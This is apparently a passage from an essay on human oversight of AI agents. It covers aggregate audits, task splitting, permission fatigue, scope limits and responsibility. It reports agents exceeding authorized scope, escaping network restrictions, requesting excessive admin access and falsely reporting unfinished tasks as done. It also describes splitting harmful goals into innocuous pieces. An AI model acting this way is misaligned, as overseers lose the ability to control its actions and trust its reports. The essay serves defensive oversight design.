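The research leader's agent might decline each meeting for a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of them. The leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern. Likewise, she might not mind the agent sending an unpublished manuscript to one colleague who asks, but after half a dozen such decisions, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow.

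Even a reviewer who caught every faulty action would miss this pattern, because no single action is faulty. A simple count could reveal it. Suppose the agent declined 30 of 50 requests from students (60%) and 30 of 150 from everyone else (20%). Comparing the two rates takes seconds and reveals a disparity that 200 careful individual reviews would miss.

Somebody still has to think of counting students separately. The leader may not realize she wants a rule about students until she sees what happens without one, which is why Baum and colleagues want people to keep revising their instructions. Counting helps less against a deliberate attack. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone can divide a harmful goal into tasks that look harmless, and an attacker would try to choose tasks that don't stand out in the totals.

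### How dividing the work can weaken control

Smaller tasks can leave reviewers with less time to judge the work, even if the total amount of work stays the same. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for one large change, and spends 5 minutes understanding the context and 55 checking the change. If the team splits the change into 12 tasks and divides the same hour among 12 reviewers, each has only enough time to understand the context and none to check the work. One person reviewing all 12 tasks in a row would avoid most of the repeated set-up and be more likely to notice how the tasks fit together.

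Splitting work into small pieces can hide a fault even from reviewers with plenty of time. One reviewer might approve a change that adds dates of birth to customer records, and another might approve a change that sends those records to a business partner. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but neither reviewer knows that the partner will now receive the dates of birth.

The person who approved the overall plan may not notice either. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. When the work involves agents from several companies, perhaps nobody can see all of it. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between such agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach.

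Tight limits also create pressure to loosen them. An agent with few permissions has to ask for more, and people tired of answering can grant broad ones. Many Claude Code users had already granted broad permissions. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A customer story in a product announcement is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

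Software can prevent some of this loosening. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and send messages could leak the records, while an agent with only one of those permissions couldn't. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and a user who grants them one at a time may never consider any of the pairs. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, so that organizations can check the rules' combined effect before an agent starts work.

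### Whether AI systems stay within their scope

"Edit only this file" can be an instruction to the agent or a restriction that the computer enforces. The calculation for isolated faults assumed an enforced restriction. If it is only an instruction, it limits damage only when the agent follows it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done.

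Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use, but people put some obstacles there on purpose to limit what it does.

In some cases, the model turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends. These results don't show how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary work, and OpenAI found the problem in time to stop the release. But they are good evidence against relying on instructions alone to limit the damage a task can do.

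An agent can also use far more power than a small request needs. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier caught the mismatch. A reviewer who checked only whether the billing access worked could easily have missed it.

Enforced limits can fail too. Digital Trends describes an OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI then stopped the training run and paused similar work. Software applies a limit the same way every time, but it can't close a gap that people left in it. Teams therefore need to test the limits by trying to get past them, much as they would test reviewers with seeded faults.

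Inaccurate reports also make it harder to check results and see patterns. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A team that wants to know what its agents did needs records from the tools they used, stored where the agents can't change them.

### Who has control and who takes the blame

Philosophers first tried to define what makes human control meaningful in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

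A system meets the **tracking** condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behavior would change if they did. One system that failed this condition was image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labeled its pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

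A nominal approval does nothing to help a system meet the tracking condition, but the system could meet it even if every review were perfunctory. The system's response to human reasons can come from the choice of task, the limits or the automated tests instead of the reviewer, and those reasons can be a designer's or a manager's.

The condition is easier to meet for reasons close to an action than for more distant ones. Baum and colleagues take this distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. A close reason might be that a calendar slot is taken, and a distant one might be a commitment to mentoring students. Small, specific tasks help an agent respond to close reasons but may do little for distant ones. An agent can have a good reason for declining each meeting and still neglect the students.

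The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can fail this condition because no one person meets both requirements. Its programmers know its limits but expect commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

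A software team could easily end up in the same position. The engineer who sets an agent's permissions assumes reviewers will catch its mistakes, and the reviewers skim because they assume the permissions make those mistakes harmless.

When something goes wrong, people may blame whoever clicked "approve". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analyzed well-known accidents with automated systems and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. As EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, presents the comparison, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

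A reviewer who has 200 tasks and six hours can spend an average of 108 seconds on each. If she misses a serious fault, the record will correctly show that she approved it. But if the organization only disciplines or replaces her, whoever reviews the next batch will still have 108 seconds per task. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of delegation just to absorb liability.

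A reviewer who approves five tasks unread, despite having plenty of time and the power to refuse, is still at least partly to blame for what she misses.

Baum and colleagues argue that the research leader who delegates the work should have to answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if her instructions were reasonable and she couldn't have foreseen the harm. By this they mean that she must explain and justify the arrangement, and a good explanation can clear her of blame. This would direct questions to someone who can change the agent's instructions or limits, which a reviewer often can't.

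Baum and colleagues concede that their approach could end up giving only the appearance of control. A manager can sign a weekly summary as automatically as a reviewer approves a task, and written instructions and inspection records would still make the arrangement look sound. They also accept that the approach would fail in practice if the person in charge had no time or support for the inspections.

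Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting points in a chain of agents where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since an agent can't pay damages, a company would presumably have to accept the liability. Each stop adds an approval request, so too many stops would lead to rubber-stamping again.

### When scoping keeps control

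Limits can make up for perfunctory reviews only if software outside the agent enforces them and they cover totals across tasks as well as single tasks. They must also hold when tired users are inclined to loosen them. An organization can require a second person to agree before anyone widens a limit. A developer who works alone can at least let each new permission expire when the task ends.

Mistakes have to remain reversible for longer than it takes someone to notice them. If a team usually discovers errors after a week, keeping backups for two days won't help. Payments, deletions without a backup and messages to outsiders need a proper review beforehand, because no later correction can fully undo them.

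Someone must also have time to look for problems across tasks and the authority to stop every task. That person should understand what the agents can do and be able to fix problems by changing the agents' limits or the reviewers' load.

One reviewer with six hours could cover much of this for 200 tasks. If five of the tasks are irreversible, she could spend five hours reviewing those and ten others chosen at random, at 20 minutes each. She would have an hour left to read the reasons for rejections, compare totals and check whether anyone had widened the limits.

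The other 185 tasks would go ahead without human review. At a fault rate of 1%, they would cause up to about 1.9 units of damage a day, compared with 1.8 if she glanced at all 200. Leaving them unread would add almost no damage and give her time to properly review the tasks where a mistake is permanent. Her random sample would cover about 200 tasks a month, which is enough to notice if the fault rate rose from 1% to 5%, but not if it rose to 2%.

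This works only because few of the tasks are irreversible. If 50 of the 200 were, reviewing those alone would take almost 17 hours a day, and dividing them into smaller tasks would probably increase that time. The organization would need to add reviewers or give the agents less of this work.
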